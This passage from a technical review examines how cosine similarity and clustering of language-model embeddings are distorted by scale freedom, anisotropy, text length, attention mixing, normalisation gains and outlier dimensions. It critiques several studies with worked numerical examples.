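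The second objective penalises the two sets of embeddings separately, which fixes the scales and leaves only rotations free. This makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues consider it an open question whether cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. When they trained models on simulated choices by 20,000 users among 1,000 items in five groups, the cosines between items looked very different under three reasonable choices of scale.

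Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. Weight decay, the usual penalty on a deep network's weights, resembles the second objective, so training probably favours some scales over others. But a scale favoured because it keeps weights small need not reflect how much a feature matters.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues in reply that the training objective causes the problem, not cosine similarity. If training requires every embedding to have length 1, rescaling a coordinate generally violates that requirement, so the coordinates' scales are no longer arbitrary. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance then also rank pairs identically, because ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos(x, y) for vectors of length 1.

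Bouhsine's proof overlooks some special cases. If all the embeddings have the form (±0.71, ±0.71), rescaling the two coordinates can turn them into (±0.87, ±0.50). Their lengths are still 1, but the cosine between the two embeddings with a positive first coordinate rises from 0 to 0.5. Such exceptions require an unusual arrangement, and the conclusion holds when there are many embeddings in varied directions.

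The reply applies to the final embeddings of models that normalise them during training, but not to the hidden layers that interpretability researchers usually study. Bouhsine names the image-text model CLIP, the image model SimCLR, the face-recognition method ArcFace and the sentence-transformers family of text encoders. Bouhsine concedes that the scaling in deep networks is opaque and that setting the lengths to 1 after training does not help. Normalisation layers inside a network do not solve this problem either, because they usually have their own trainable scales.

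### Anisotropy and the shared offset

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so it also depends on where the origin lies. If we add 100 to the second coordinate of each of the four points, the cosine of every pair rises to about 0.98 or more, even for (10, 1) and (−10, −1), which previously pointed in opposite directions. k-means still returns the same clusters, because the distances between the points have not changed.

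Embeddings from trained networks often have such an offset, which makes them anisotropic. A common measure of anisotropy is the average cosine of random pairs. A simple model of a token's embedding is

h = μ + σε

where μ is a vector that all tokens share, ε is random noise with a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions, and σ sets the size of the noise. The noise vectors of two tokens are nearly perpendicular when d is large, so the dot product of the two embeddings is about ‖μ‖². Each embedding has a squared length of about ‖μ‖² + σ²d. The expected cosine is therefore about 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖² compares the noise with the shared vector. The stronger the shared vector, the smaller ρ is and the closer the cosine comes to 1, even though the tokens have nothing else in common.

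In the 21 models that Holmström and colleagues studied, the average cosine of random pairs was between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where the languages overlapped most. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures the offset more directly. It averages the embeddings of each word piece over its uses, then divides the distance of these averages from their common centre by the distance of that centre from the origin. The ratio is about 0.8 in the early and middle layers of GPT-2 and 0.3 in the last layer. Squaring it gives a rough value of ρ. For the averages of unrelated word pieces, the formula then implies cosines of about 0.6 in the early and middle layers and 0.9 in the last.

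Cosine similarity also depends on which vectors are read out of the model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports on Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the average cosine similarity was 0.9999 between the final states and 0.453 between the sentences' averaged token outputs.

A high average cosine does not show how many directions the embeddings vary in. Random pairs of embeddings had an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but Holmström and colleagues needed 3,477 directions to cover 98% of the variance in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) similarly uses a separate score, IsoScore, to measure how evenly embeddings fill the space. IsoScore does not change when every embedding moves by the same vector.

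A cosine of 0.9 may be unremarkable in one model and very high in another. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) deals with this by subtracting the average cosine of unrelated questions, calculated separately for each model and layer. That baseline exceeded 0.90 for several Qwen models.

A single baseline per layer is not always enough, because some words have more scattered embeddings than others. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took pairs of sentences that use a word in either the same sense or two different senses, and chose a cosine threshold on BERT's embeddings to separate the two cases. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, human judges had marked 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% exceeded the threshold. In a sample of 39,621 words, the embeddings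 of frequent words also varied more from one sentence to another. In the model above, a wider spread around the same offset means a larger ρ and a lower cosine. A low cosine between two uses of a common word may therefore reflect the word's frequency rather than a difference in meaning.

### Why averaging makes long inputs look alike

Researchers often compare whole texts by the cosine of their mean-pooled embeddings. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, compares translations this way at each layer and describes the method as robust even when tokenization differs greatly between languages. Mitra and Kumar (2026) argue in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* that the number of tokens can affect the result regardless of content.

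Their argument uses the model h = μ + σε. Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged, but the independent noise vectors partly cancel, and the squared length of the noise falls from σ²d to σ²d/n. Longer texts therefore have averages closer to μ, and so closer in angle to each other. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

cos ≈ 1/√((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, unit noise and a shared vector of length 10, which makes ρ about 41. With these values, the formula gives a cosine similarity of 0.71 for two 100-token inputs, 0.20 for two 10-token inputs and 0.37 for one of each, even though none of the inputs has any content.

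They also say that the effect grows with anisotropy, which they identify with ρ. That identification is wrong, because a stronger shared vector increases anisotropy but lowers ρ. The next table keeps the noise fixed and varies the shared vector.

| Length of shared vector | ρ | Two single tokens | Two 10-token inputs | Two 100-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 41 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
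| 64 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 640 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

Length has no effect when there is no shared vector, because averages of any length are then unrelated, and almost none when the shared vector is very strong, because even single tokens are then almost parallel. The gap between 10-token and 100-token inputs is widest when ρ is about 32, so the synthetic test came close to the worst case. The derivation, however, assumes that the shared vector is much longer than the noise, as in the last row, where length hardly matters. The GPT-2 measurements imply values of ρ below 1, which suggests that the effects are small in absolute terms. Tokens in a real text are also not independent, since they share a topic and attention mixes their content, and noise that they all have in common does not cancel in the average.

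Experiments on real text show that text length affects cosine similarity, though the effect depends on the encoder. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 to 150 words and calculated the average cosine between comments. In DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. In BGE, an encoder trained for sentence similarity, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. In mpnet, also trained for sentence similarity, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

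The rise in DeBERTa was eight times the size of an earlier result published by Liu. That study found that comments by conservative users in one forum became more alike after December 2022, by 0.0081 relative to their previous trend. Comments by liberal users in a comparable forum changed much less. The conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stabilised. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, they still obtained 81% of the difference between the two groups. When they compared only comments of similar length with each other, no encoder showed a statistically significant difference.

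*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) correlates each coordinate of 4,410 text embeddings with length and finds no pattern strong enough to alter cosine similarity materially. However, this test can miss the effect that Mitra and Kumar describe. In their model, every coordinate has the same expected value for short and long texts, and only the noise around it shrinks as texts get longer, so no coordinate need correlate with length. Liu and Shu tested the effect of length more directly by cutting the same texts to different lengths.

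Centring, which subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, removes the shared vector but does not reliably bring the average cosine close to zero. In DeBERTa, the average cosine after centring was 0.337 for 10-word comments, 0.026 for 40-word comments and 0.321 for 150-word comments, because very short and very long comments lay in separate regions away from the mean.

Centring can reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu re-analysed 293 short stories from an experiment in which some writers had received an idea from an AI system. Before centring, the stories with AI ideas were more alike than the others under all three encoders, and after centring they were less alike under all three. Stories with AI ideas lay closer to the overall mean, so centring left them with short vectors. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it gave the small differences between these stories as much weight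 as the large differences between the others. Squared distance from each group's mean takes vector length into account, and by this measure the stories with AI ideas were again more alike. Liu and Shu recommend comparing such distances among texts of similar length.

### The dispute over pivot programming languages

The length effect matters for a dispute about whether multilingual models process other languages through a central "pivot" language. Several studies have proposed English as the pivot for natural language, and some have proposed Python for code. Mitra and Kumar took 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and calculated the "Python proximity" of four code models. This is the average cosine between the other languages' solutions and the Python solution, minus the average cosine among the other languages. A regression on the ratio of the shortest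 to the longest solution, in tokens, explained 52–75% of the problem-to-problem variation in Python proximity. Adding the depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of common tokens raised this by at most one percentage point.

Mitra and Kumar then replaced cosine similarity with CKA, a score that compares two whole sets of embeddings. In CodeLlama-7B, the explained variation fell from 72% to 13%, and the standardised coefficient of the length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. They conclude that Python's special position was an artefact of its short solutions.

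The regressions show that Python proximity is closely related to length, but the proposed explanation conflicts with the formula, which gives shorter inputs lower expected cosines. Python's short solutions should therefore make it look less similar to the other languages. The positive coefficient is consistent with this, since a higher length ratio means more equal lengths. Length may explain why proximity to Python varies between problems without explaining why it is high on average.

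The comparison with CKA is also weaker than it looks. Holmström and colleagues list only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling as transformations that leave linear CKA unchanged, whereas Mitra and Kumar claim that every invertible linear transformation does. The four points are a counterexample to that claim, because standardising them is an invertible linear transformation, yet the linear CKA between the original and standardised points is 0.71 instead of 1. Mitra and Kumar also calculated CKA only on tokens that appear in both texts, so they did not compare the two measures on the same data.

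For French and German translations in the language model Mistral-7B, length explained 23% and 33% of the variation in cosine similarity with the English sentences, but less than 1% of the variation in CKA. CKA averaged 0.9997, so there was almost no variation to explain. Mitra and Kumar's printed formula omits the centring step. If they calculated CKA that way, a strong shared vector alone would push the score towards 1.

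They also include the 2024 study of Llama-2 by Wendler and colleagues, one of the main targets of their criticism, among the claims based on averaged cosines. According to Holmström and colleagues, however, that study used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into predictions of words. An effect of averaging on cosine similarity does not undermine that evidence.

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, corrected for both anisotropy and length when they studied the pivot question. They tested three code models on solutions to competition problems in eleven programming languages. The average cosine of random pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 across the models' layers. Average solution length ranged from 279 characters in Python to 1,705 in Rust. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between a language's average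 length and its similarity to English problem descriptions reached 0.96 in absolute value. They therefore centred the embeddings and kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters. The length filter reduced the ratio of the longest language average to the shortest from about six to 1.6.

After these corrections, no programming language was consistently central in the comparisons between languages. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English in all three models, while Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest from it. Diera and colleagues suggest that Python appears to have a special role because it is close to English, not because it is central among programming languages.

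Centred cosines are poorly suited to finding a centre. If a language's average embedding equals the overall mean, centring turns it into the zero vector, which has no direction to compare. If the average is very close to the overall mean, its direction after centring depends largely on noise. The distance from each language's average to the overall mean would measure centrality directly.

A second test by Diera and colleagues avoids comparing language averages. They rotated the embeddings of two languages into the space of a third, the candidate pivot, and checked how well a solution in one language could retrieve the solution to the same problem in the other. They ranked the candidates for each pair of languages and averaged the ranks. For retrieval between programming languages, six candidates had similar average ranks, from 4.36 for PHP to 4.81 for Go, and Python was second to last with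 5.90. For retrieval from English descriptions to code, Ruby and Python were clearly ahead, with average ranks of 2.43 and 3.23. This agrees with the corrected cosines, but the researchers imposed the rotation themselves, so the test measures how useful each space is as an intermediary. Diera and colleagues note that only interventions could show whether a model uses such an intermediary.

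## How attention mixes content between tokens

Every attention step copies content between tokens, so two tokens from the same sentence may fall into the same cluster even if they have little else in common.

### One attention step

For token i, a single attention step computes

Attention(xᵢ) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), with sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)/√m

Q, K and W are matrices that the network learns. Q xᵢ is the query of token i, and K xⱼ is the key of token j. Both vectors have m dimensions. The score sᵢⱼ is high when the query and the key match. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A real layer runs several such computations, called heads, and adds their outputs. In BERT, every token can draw on the whole text. Models that generate text, such as Llama, use a causal mask, which sets the weights on later tokens to zero.

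Suppose "river" has the vector (0, 1), "bank" has the vector (1, 0), W leaves vectors unchanged, and attention from "bank" puts a weight of 0.5 on each word. The attention output for "bank" is (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to both words' vectors. The residual connection adds this output to the original vector for "bank", which gives (1.5, 0.5). The result has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original vector for "bank" and 0.32 with the vector for "river".

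In a trained network, W can also write the content of "river" into directions that "bank" does not use. This preserves the original content of "bank" but still changes the distances between the vectors.

### From token clusters to prompt clusters

A simplified model shows how repeated mixing affects a cluster analysis. At each layer, every token keeps 80% of its vector and receives 20% of its prompt's average vector. This is the residual update x + 0.25 × average, apart from an overall scale that affects neither k-means nor cosine similarity. The average stays the same, but each token's difference from it shrinks by 20% per layer, so about 7% (0.8¹²) of that difference remains after 12 layers.

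Suppose each token's vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one shared by all tokens, one shared only by tokens in the same prompt, and one unique to that token. Their squared lengths are initially 1, 1 and 8.

| | Before mixing | After 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between tokens of the same prompt | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Cosine between tokens of different prompts | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Share of the variance that the prompts explain | 11% | 96% |

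If we run k-means with k = 10 on the last-layer tokens of ten prompts, it will tend to group them by prompt, whatever the tokens mean. The differences between tokens in the same prompt are small by then, but a linear probe can still decode them if they lie in a direction where the prompts do not vary, because it can amplify small differences. Subtracting each prompt's average before clustering would undo the mixing exactly in this model, but in a real network it would remove only the part that all of the prompt's tokens share.

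The effect of this mixing on clusters of whole texts depends on which vector represents each text. In the simplified model, mean-pooled embeddings are the same at every layer, but the last token's vector shifts from representing mostly the last word piece to representing mostly the prompt. An analyst who clusters texts by their last tokens would therefore see clusters of related texts sharpen with depth, even though every layer performs the same fixed averaging.

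*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two influences by comparing Wikipedia sequences at the final token, which is the same in every sequence, and separately at the fourth token from the end, which varies. When all the final tokens are full stops at the same position, they enter the network with the same vector, so any later difference between them must come from the context.

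If a causal mask limits each token to averaging over itself and earlier tokens, the first token never changes, and with unlimited depth all the others converge on it. The second token's difference from the first shrinks by a tenth per layer, which leaves 28% after 12 layers. If every prompt begins with the same start marker, unlimited mixing of this kind would also erase the differences between prompts.

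### Rank collapse without residual connections

Attention mixes tokens much faster when nothing preserves the original vectors. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, analysed networks made only of attention layers. They proved that if r measures how far the token vectors are from being identical, one layer reduces r to at most c × r³, where c depends on the size of the weight matrices and the number of heads. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. This convergence is called rank collapse because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank 1.

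The cube arises because similar tokens also have similar attention weights. If all tokens had the same vector, they would all have the same query and receive the same average. When they differ slightly, the part of the scores that varies between them is of order r², and it multiplies differences of order r, giving a term of order r³. The theorem guarantees collapse only if c × r² is below 1 at the start, but Dong and colleagues observed collapse well outside this range.

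Real transformers also contain residual connections, MLPs and normalisation, and Dong and colleagues considered each. With residual connections, the output is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either passes through an attention head or skips attention. One path skips attention at every layer and carries the original vector to the end. In the simplified model, the 7% that survives is the weight of this path. Dong and colleagues proved that, with residual connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep r from shrinking at any depth. Their example sets the attention output to zero, so the proof shows that collapse is avoidable but not that trained networks avoid it. MLPs can slow the collapse. They argue that normalisation cannot prevent it, because rescaling does not raise the rank of a matrix.

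Dong and colleagues also tested three models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. With the residual connections removed, the tokens in all three models quickly became almost identical, both before and after training. This collapse did not happen in the intact models. However, removing the connections from a trained model is a crude intervention, because it gives the MLPs inputs unlike any in their training. Dong and colleagues expect the collapse would be slower if the networks were retrained.

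A further experiment suggests that content rarely has to pass through many attention steps to be useful. Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers on three tasks and computed predictions from paths of one length at a time. Predictions from paths with one attention step had an accuracy above 0.8 for memorising random labels and above 0.6 for sorting letters. Predictions from long paths were little better than guessing. If larger language models behave the same way, they mix tokens less thoroughly than their number of layers suggests.

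### Clusters that attention produces by itself

Attention can also gather tokens into several clusters before it makes them all alike. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat depth as time and tokens as particles that attract one another. They prove that the particles tend to gather around limiting objects as time goes to infinity. The initial tokens determine where these objects lie, and the matrix that plays the role of W determines their type.

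Tokens cluster because each one gives most weight to the tokens that match it best, moves towards them, and then matches them even better. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) describes how this produces "leaders" that attract all the tokens near them. The paper proves that, for some choices of weights, the tokens eventually merge into a single cluster, though this may take an extremely large number of layers. In its simulations with other weights, the tokens stayed in a few clusters for a long time, which the paper describes as more consistent with trained models.

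Later work focuses on this intermediate phase. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) describes it mathematically for prompts with very many tokens, from the starting positions until the first clusters appear. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, derives exact clustering rates for a special case in which all pairs of tokens are at the same angle. He also shows that common normalisation schemes change how fast tokens draw together, which is compatible with Dong and colleagues' claim that normalisation cannot stop the collapse.

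A group of tokens in a cluster plot of a deep layer need not be a category that the network learned, because the feedback loop produces groups from the starting positions and a fixed rule. But trained models break several assumptions of the theory. Their weights differ from layer to layer, whereas the 2023 proof by Geshkovski and colleagues keeps them constant. They have dozens of layers, not infinitely many, and their MLPs move each token separately between attention steps. The theory therefore makes clustering by attention plausible but cannot show how much of it occurs in a given model.

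### Attention as a source of anisotropy

Mixing within a prompt does not explain why the vectors of tokens from unrelated texts also point in similar directions. One proposed explanation is that training pushes the vectors of rare words in a common direction, because it does this to every word that does not occur in a given place, and rare words are nearly always among them. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. They found the same similarity of direction, called anisotropy, in language models that build words from characters, in transformers trained on data other than text, and in untrained transformer layers.

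They propose that anisotropy helps attention to be selective. During training, queries and keys drifted along a shared direction, which made their dot products larger in absolute value. Suppose two keys have components of 1.0 and 1.1 along that direction. A query with a component of 1 gives them scores that differ by 0.1, so the second key receives about 1.1 times the weight of the first. If the query's component grows to 20, the scores differ by 2 and the second key receives about 7.4 times the weight. A large shared component therefore lets small differences between keys produce sharp attention.

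The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. An earlier version of the work, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), acknowledged that its analysis of untrained layers left out training dynamics. The 2024 paper added observations of queries and keys during training, but these show only that the drift and the sharp attention occur together, not that one requires the other. Whatever its origin, a direction shared by all tokens raises every cosine similarity but leaves k-means clusters unchanged, whereas mixing within prompts can produce entirely different clusters.

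### How much of a token survives

Attention weights are a poor measure of mixing because they leave out the lengths of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) therefore split each token's updated vector into the part that comes from other tokens and the part that comes from the token itself, and compared their lengths. Once they included the residual connection and normalisation, attention between tokens had less effect on the vectors than researchers had assumed.

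Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, instead tried to recover the original input token from BERT's hidden vectors. Tokens remained largely identifiable throughout the network, though they became gradually harder to identify in deeper layers. The researchers also used gradients to measure how much each input token influenced a hidden vector, and found strong mixing between tokens. These results are compatible because a vector of 768 numbers has room for both a token's identity and a great deal of context, and a classifier needs only enough information about the identity to rule out other tokens.

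*OrthoRank* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between a token's vectors at different layers in five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For most tokens, vectors from adjacent layers were similar, but the differences accumulated until vectors from distant layers were dissimilar. The first token, however, barely changed direction after a certain layer. These similarities reflect the total change from both attention and MLPs, so they don't measure mixing between tokens separately.

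More direct evidence of mixing is that a probe can predict a property of one word from the vector of another. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on five-word sentences to predict, for example, whether the subject is animate. In BERT, the probes succeeded from every position in the sentence. In a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters, they succeeded from the word's own position and later ones but had severe difficulty from earlier positions, which the causal mask prevents from receiving any information about that word. A cluster of "animate" vectors in a layer where this mixing has occurred may therefore include the vectors of verbs and articles that are only near an animate noun.

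### Similarity within and between prompts

Two papers appear to disagree about whether cosine similarity between token vectors rises with depth in Llama models. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) found that it does in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) compared the last-token vectors of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and found that the average cosine hardly changed with depth. It stayed around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, except in the last layer, where a final normalisation alters the vectors.

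Schulte and Rügamer point out that the earlier study compared tokens within one prompt, where they consider a rise natural because the same tokens influence all the vectors. We can use the three-part description of a token's vector to check that both results can hold at once. The next table uses invented numbers for the share of squared length in each part.

| | Shared by all tokens | Shared within the prompt | The token's own | Cosine within a prompt | Cosine between prompts |
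|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Late layer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Content about the prompt replaces content about the token, while the part that all tokens share keeps its relative size. Averaging alone would not produce this pattern. In the simplified model of mixing, the cosine between prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.49 because the token's own part shrank and nothing replaced it. A flat line therefore suggests that the layers also add content that distinguishes one prompt from another. Schulte and Rügamer similarly suggest that a model has to add the prompt's specific context to the last token to predict the next word.

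They also found that the last tokens of different prompts move further apart with depth. Two vectors of length R with cosine c are R√(2(1 − c)) apart, which is about 1.26R in Llama and Mistral and 0.63R in Pythia. Since c stays roughly constant, the distances grow mainly because the vectors get longer. Lengthening all the vectors by the same factor changes neither their cosines nor their k-means clusters, so the larger distances do not mean that the prompts form clearer clusters.

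The finding that cosine similarity rises within prompts is less secure than the finding that it stays flat between them. In an earlier version of their paper, Viswanathan and colleagues reported that the rise was larger when they shuffled a prompt's tokens, and that cosines in ordinary prompts stayed closer to zero. If the rise reflected tokens increasingly encoding a shared topic, shuffling should have weakened it. The current version omits this comparison.

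Measured similarity also depends on which tokens are compared. In the Llama models that *OrthoRank* examined, tokens grew more similar to the first token over the layers, even at a distance of 1,000 positions, but their similarity to the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend. Both findings can hold because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the first token, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of only 0.09 with each other. An average over pairs that include the first token can therefore rise while most other pairs change little.

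The first token can also dominate a mean-pooled embedding. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mean pooling in models with a causal mask gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random ones. The cause was a single early token with extremely large activations, so the researchers left out the first position. For example, if two five-token inputs share a first vector of length 100, and their other vectors have length 1 and are unrelated, the cosine between the averages is 10,000/10,004, or 0.9996. A shared start marker has this effect because a causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every prompt.

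### Switching Llama to bidirectional attention

If attention causes tokens to resemble one another, removing the causal mask should change how similar they are. Earlier comparisons had found lower anisotropy in bidirectional models, so Feng and colleagues expected bidirectional attention to reduce it in Llama. They compared the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a version that other researchers had adapted to attend in both directions. The adapted model had also been trained further to fill in masked words.

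Contrary to what they expected, randomly sampled words had a higher average cosine in the bidirectional version at every layer. Words from the same sentence also grew more alike with depth. The paper's conclusion states that bidirectional attention increases "isotropy", which contradicts its measurements and appears to be a slip. A causal mask gives each token a different set of tokens to draw on, whereas bidirectional attention gives them all the same set. This may explain the convergence within sentences, but it would not directly explain why words from different sentences became more similar. The extra training may have contributed to both changes, and the experiment did not test this with a model that received the same training but kept its causal mask.

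Two further versions had also received contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart. Unsupervised contrastive training, which needs no labelled pairs, lowered the similarity between random words, but similarity within sentences remained about as high as in the original Llama. Correcting anisotropy across a whole collection therefore does not necessarily remove the similarity between tokens that comes from sharing a sentence. Supervised contrastive training produced the version with the highest similarity between random words, yet probes on its embeddings generally outperformed those on the other models.

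## Normalisation layers and outlier dimensions

Normalisation layers rescale a token's vector before or after each attention and MLP step. An analyst who extracts "the embedding at layer 10" therefore has to choose whether to read it before or after normalisation, and the choice can change which inputs look similar. In many transformers, a few coordinates also have such large values that they determine most of the similarity between embeddings.

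### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

LayerNorm transforms a vector x with d coordinates as follows:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m)/s + β

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors that the network learns. As Murphy (2026) notes in *Tracing Distinguishability Through Transformer Processing with Stochastic LayerNorm*, every vector has a length of √d before the gain and bias act on it, so all the vectors lie on a sphere and their original lengths are lost. Llama, Qwen and many other recent language models use the simpler RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction and the bias:

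RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ √d x/‖x‖

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's own coordinates from each coordinate, whereas centring subtracts the average embedding of the whole data set from each vector. An offset that all embeddings share therefore largely survives LayerNorm. After LayerNorm's subtraction, the cosine of two vectors equals the correlation between their coordinates. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine and correlation on 19 text encoders and found that they ranked pairs of sentences in almost the same order.

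The next table shows how the reading point affects three vectors, A = (3, 4), B = (9, 12) and C = (3, −4), in a layer that uses RMSNorm with a gain of (2, 0.5).

| Where the analyst reads the vectors | Distance A–B | Distance A–C | Cosine of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | 10 | 8 | −0.28 |
| After normalisation, before the gain | 0 | 2.26 | −0.28 |
| After the gain | 0 | 1.13 | 0.80 |

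Before normalisation, A is closer to C than to B. Normalisation maps A and B to the same point because they differ only in length. The gain then shrinks the coordinate in which A and C differ, which makes them look similar.

The values of the gain are partly arbitrary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, omit it from their RMSNorm formula because a linear map always follows and its weight matrix can absorb the gain. If we double one entry of the gain and halve the matching column of every matrix that multiplies the vector, the network's output stays the same. With LayerNorm, we must also double the matching entry of the bias. The last two rows of the table could therefore describe two networks that make identical predictions, although the cosine is −0.28 in one and 0.80 in the other. Steck and colleagues found the same scaling freedom in linear models,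 and here it holds exactly inside a deep network. Using the vector from before the gain is applied avoids the problem.

### Pre-norm and post-norm transformers

The argument about the gain requires that only linear maps read the normalised vector. Whether this is true depends on where the network places its normalisation:

Pre-norm: x ← x + F(Norm(x))

Post-norm: x ← Norm(x + F(x))

F stands for an attention or MLP step. In a pre-norm transformer such as GPT-2 or Llama, the normalised vector goes only to F, which begins with linear maps, so halving their weights can compensate for a doubled gain. In a post-norm transformer such as BERT, the normalised vector also enters the next addition, where halving a weight matrix cannot compensate. The gain therefore cannot be changed freely, but it still affects every embedding the analyst extracts, because the output of each block already includes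 it.

In a pre-norm transformer, nothing rescales the residual stream between blocks. If one block adds a huge value to a coordinate, the value stays there until a later block cancels it. The model normalises the stream only at the end, before predicting a word. Software often returns the last layer's output after this step but the other layers' outputs before it, so an apparent change at the last layer may come from the final normalisation rather than the layer itself.

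### Outlier dimensions in four language models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed how strongly single coordinates can affect cosine similarity. They examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they could split it into the contribution of each one:

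contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average cosine similarity, compared with the roughly 0.13% it would supply if all coordinates contributed equally. In the model's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions, and other researchers call them outlier dimensions.

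A coordinate with the same large value in every vector would raise every cosine without greatly changing which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the coordinates with the largest contributions, recalculated the cosines of the same pairs, and correlated the new values with the old. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates account for.

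| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² after removing one coordinate | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

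In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate out of 768 therefore largely determined which tokens looked similar, although the average cosine was only moderately high. By contrast, in every model except RoBERTa, r² was above 0.99 after removing one coordinate from the vectors that enter the first block. In a plot of cosine similarity against depth, the values may therefore reflect the whole embedding in early layers but only one to three coordinates in late ones.

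k-means uses Euclidean distance, which is also vulnerable. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three coordinates with the highest variance from layer 9 of GPT-2, the remaining distances explained only 0.2% of the variation in the original ones. In BERT's last layer, by contrast, they still explained 99%. The results for RoBERTa and XLNet are uninformative, because the paper prints exactly the same figures for Euclidean distance as for cosine similarity, which is probably a copying error.

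They then tested whether the same coordinates dominate the models' predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how far the predicted word probabilities shifted over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had very little effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Outlier dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but far less than their influence on similarity would suggest.

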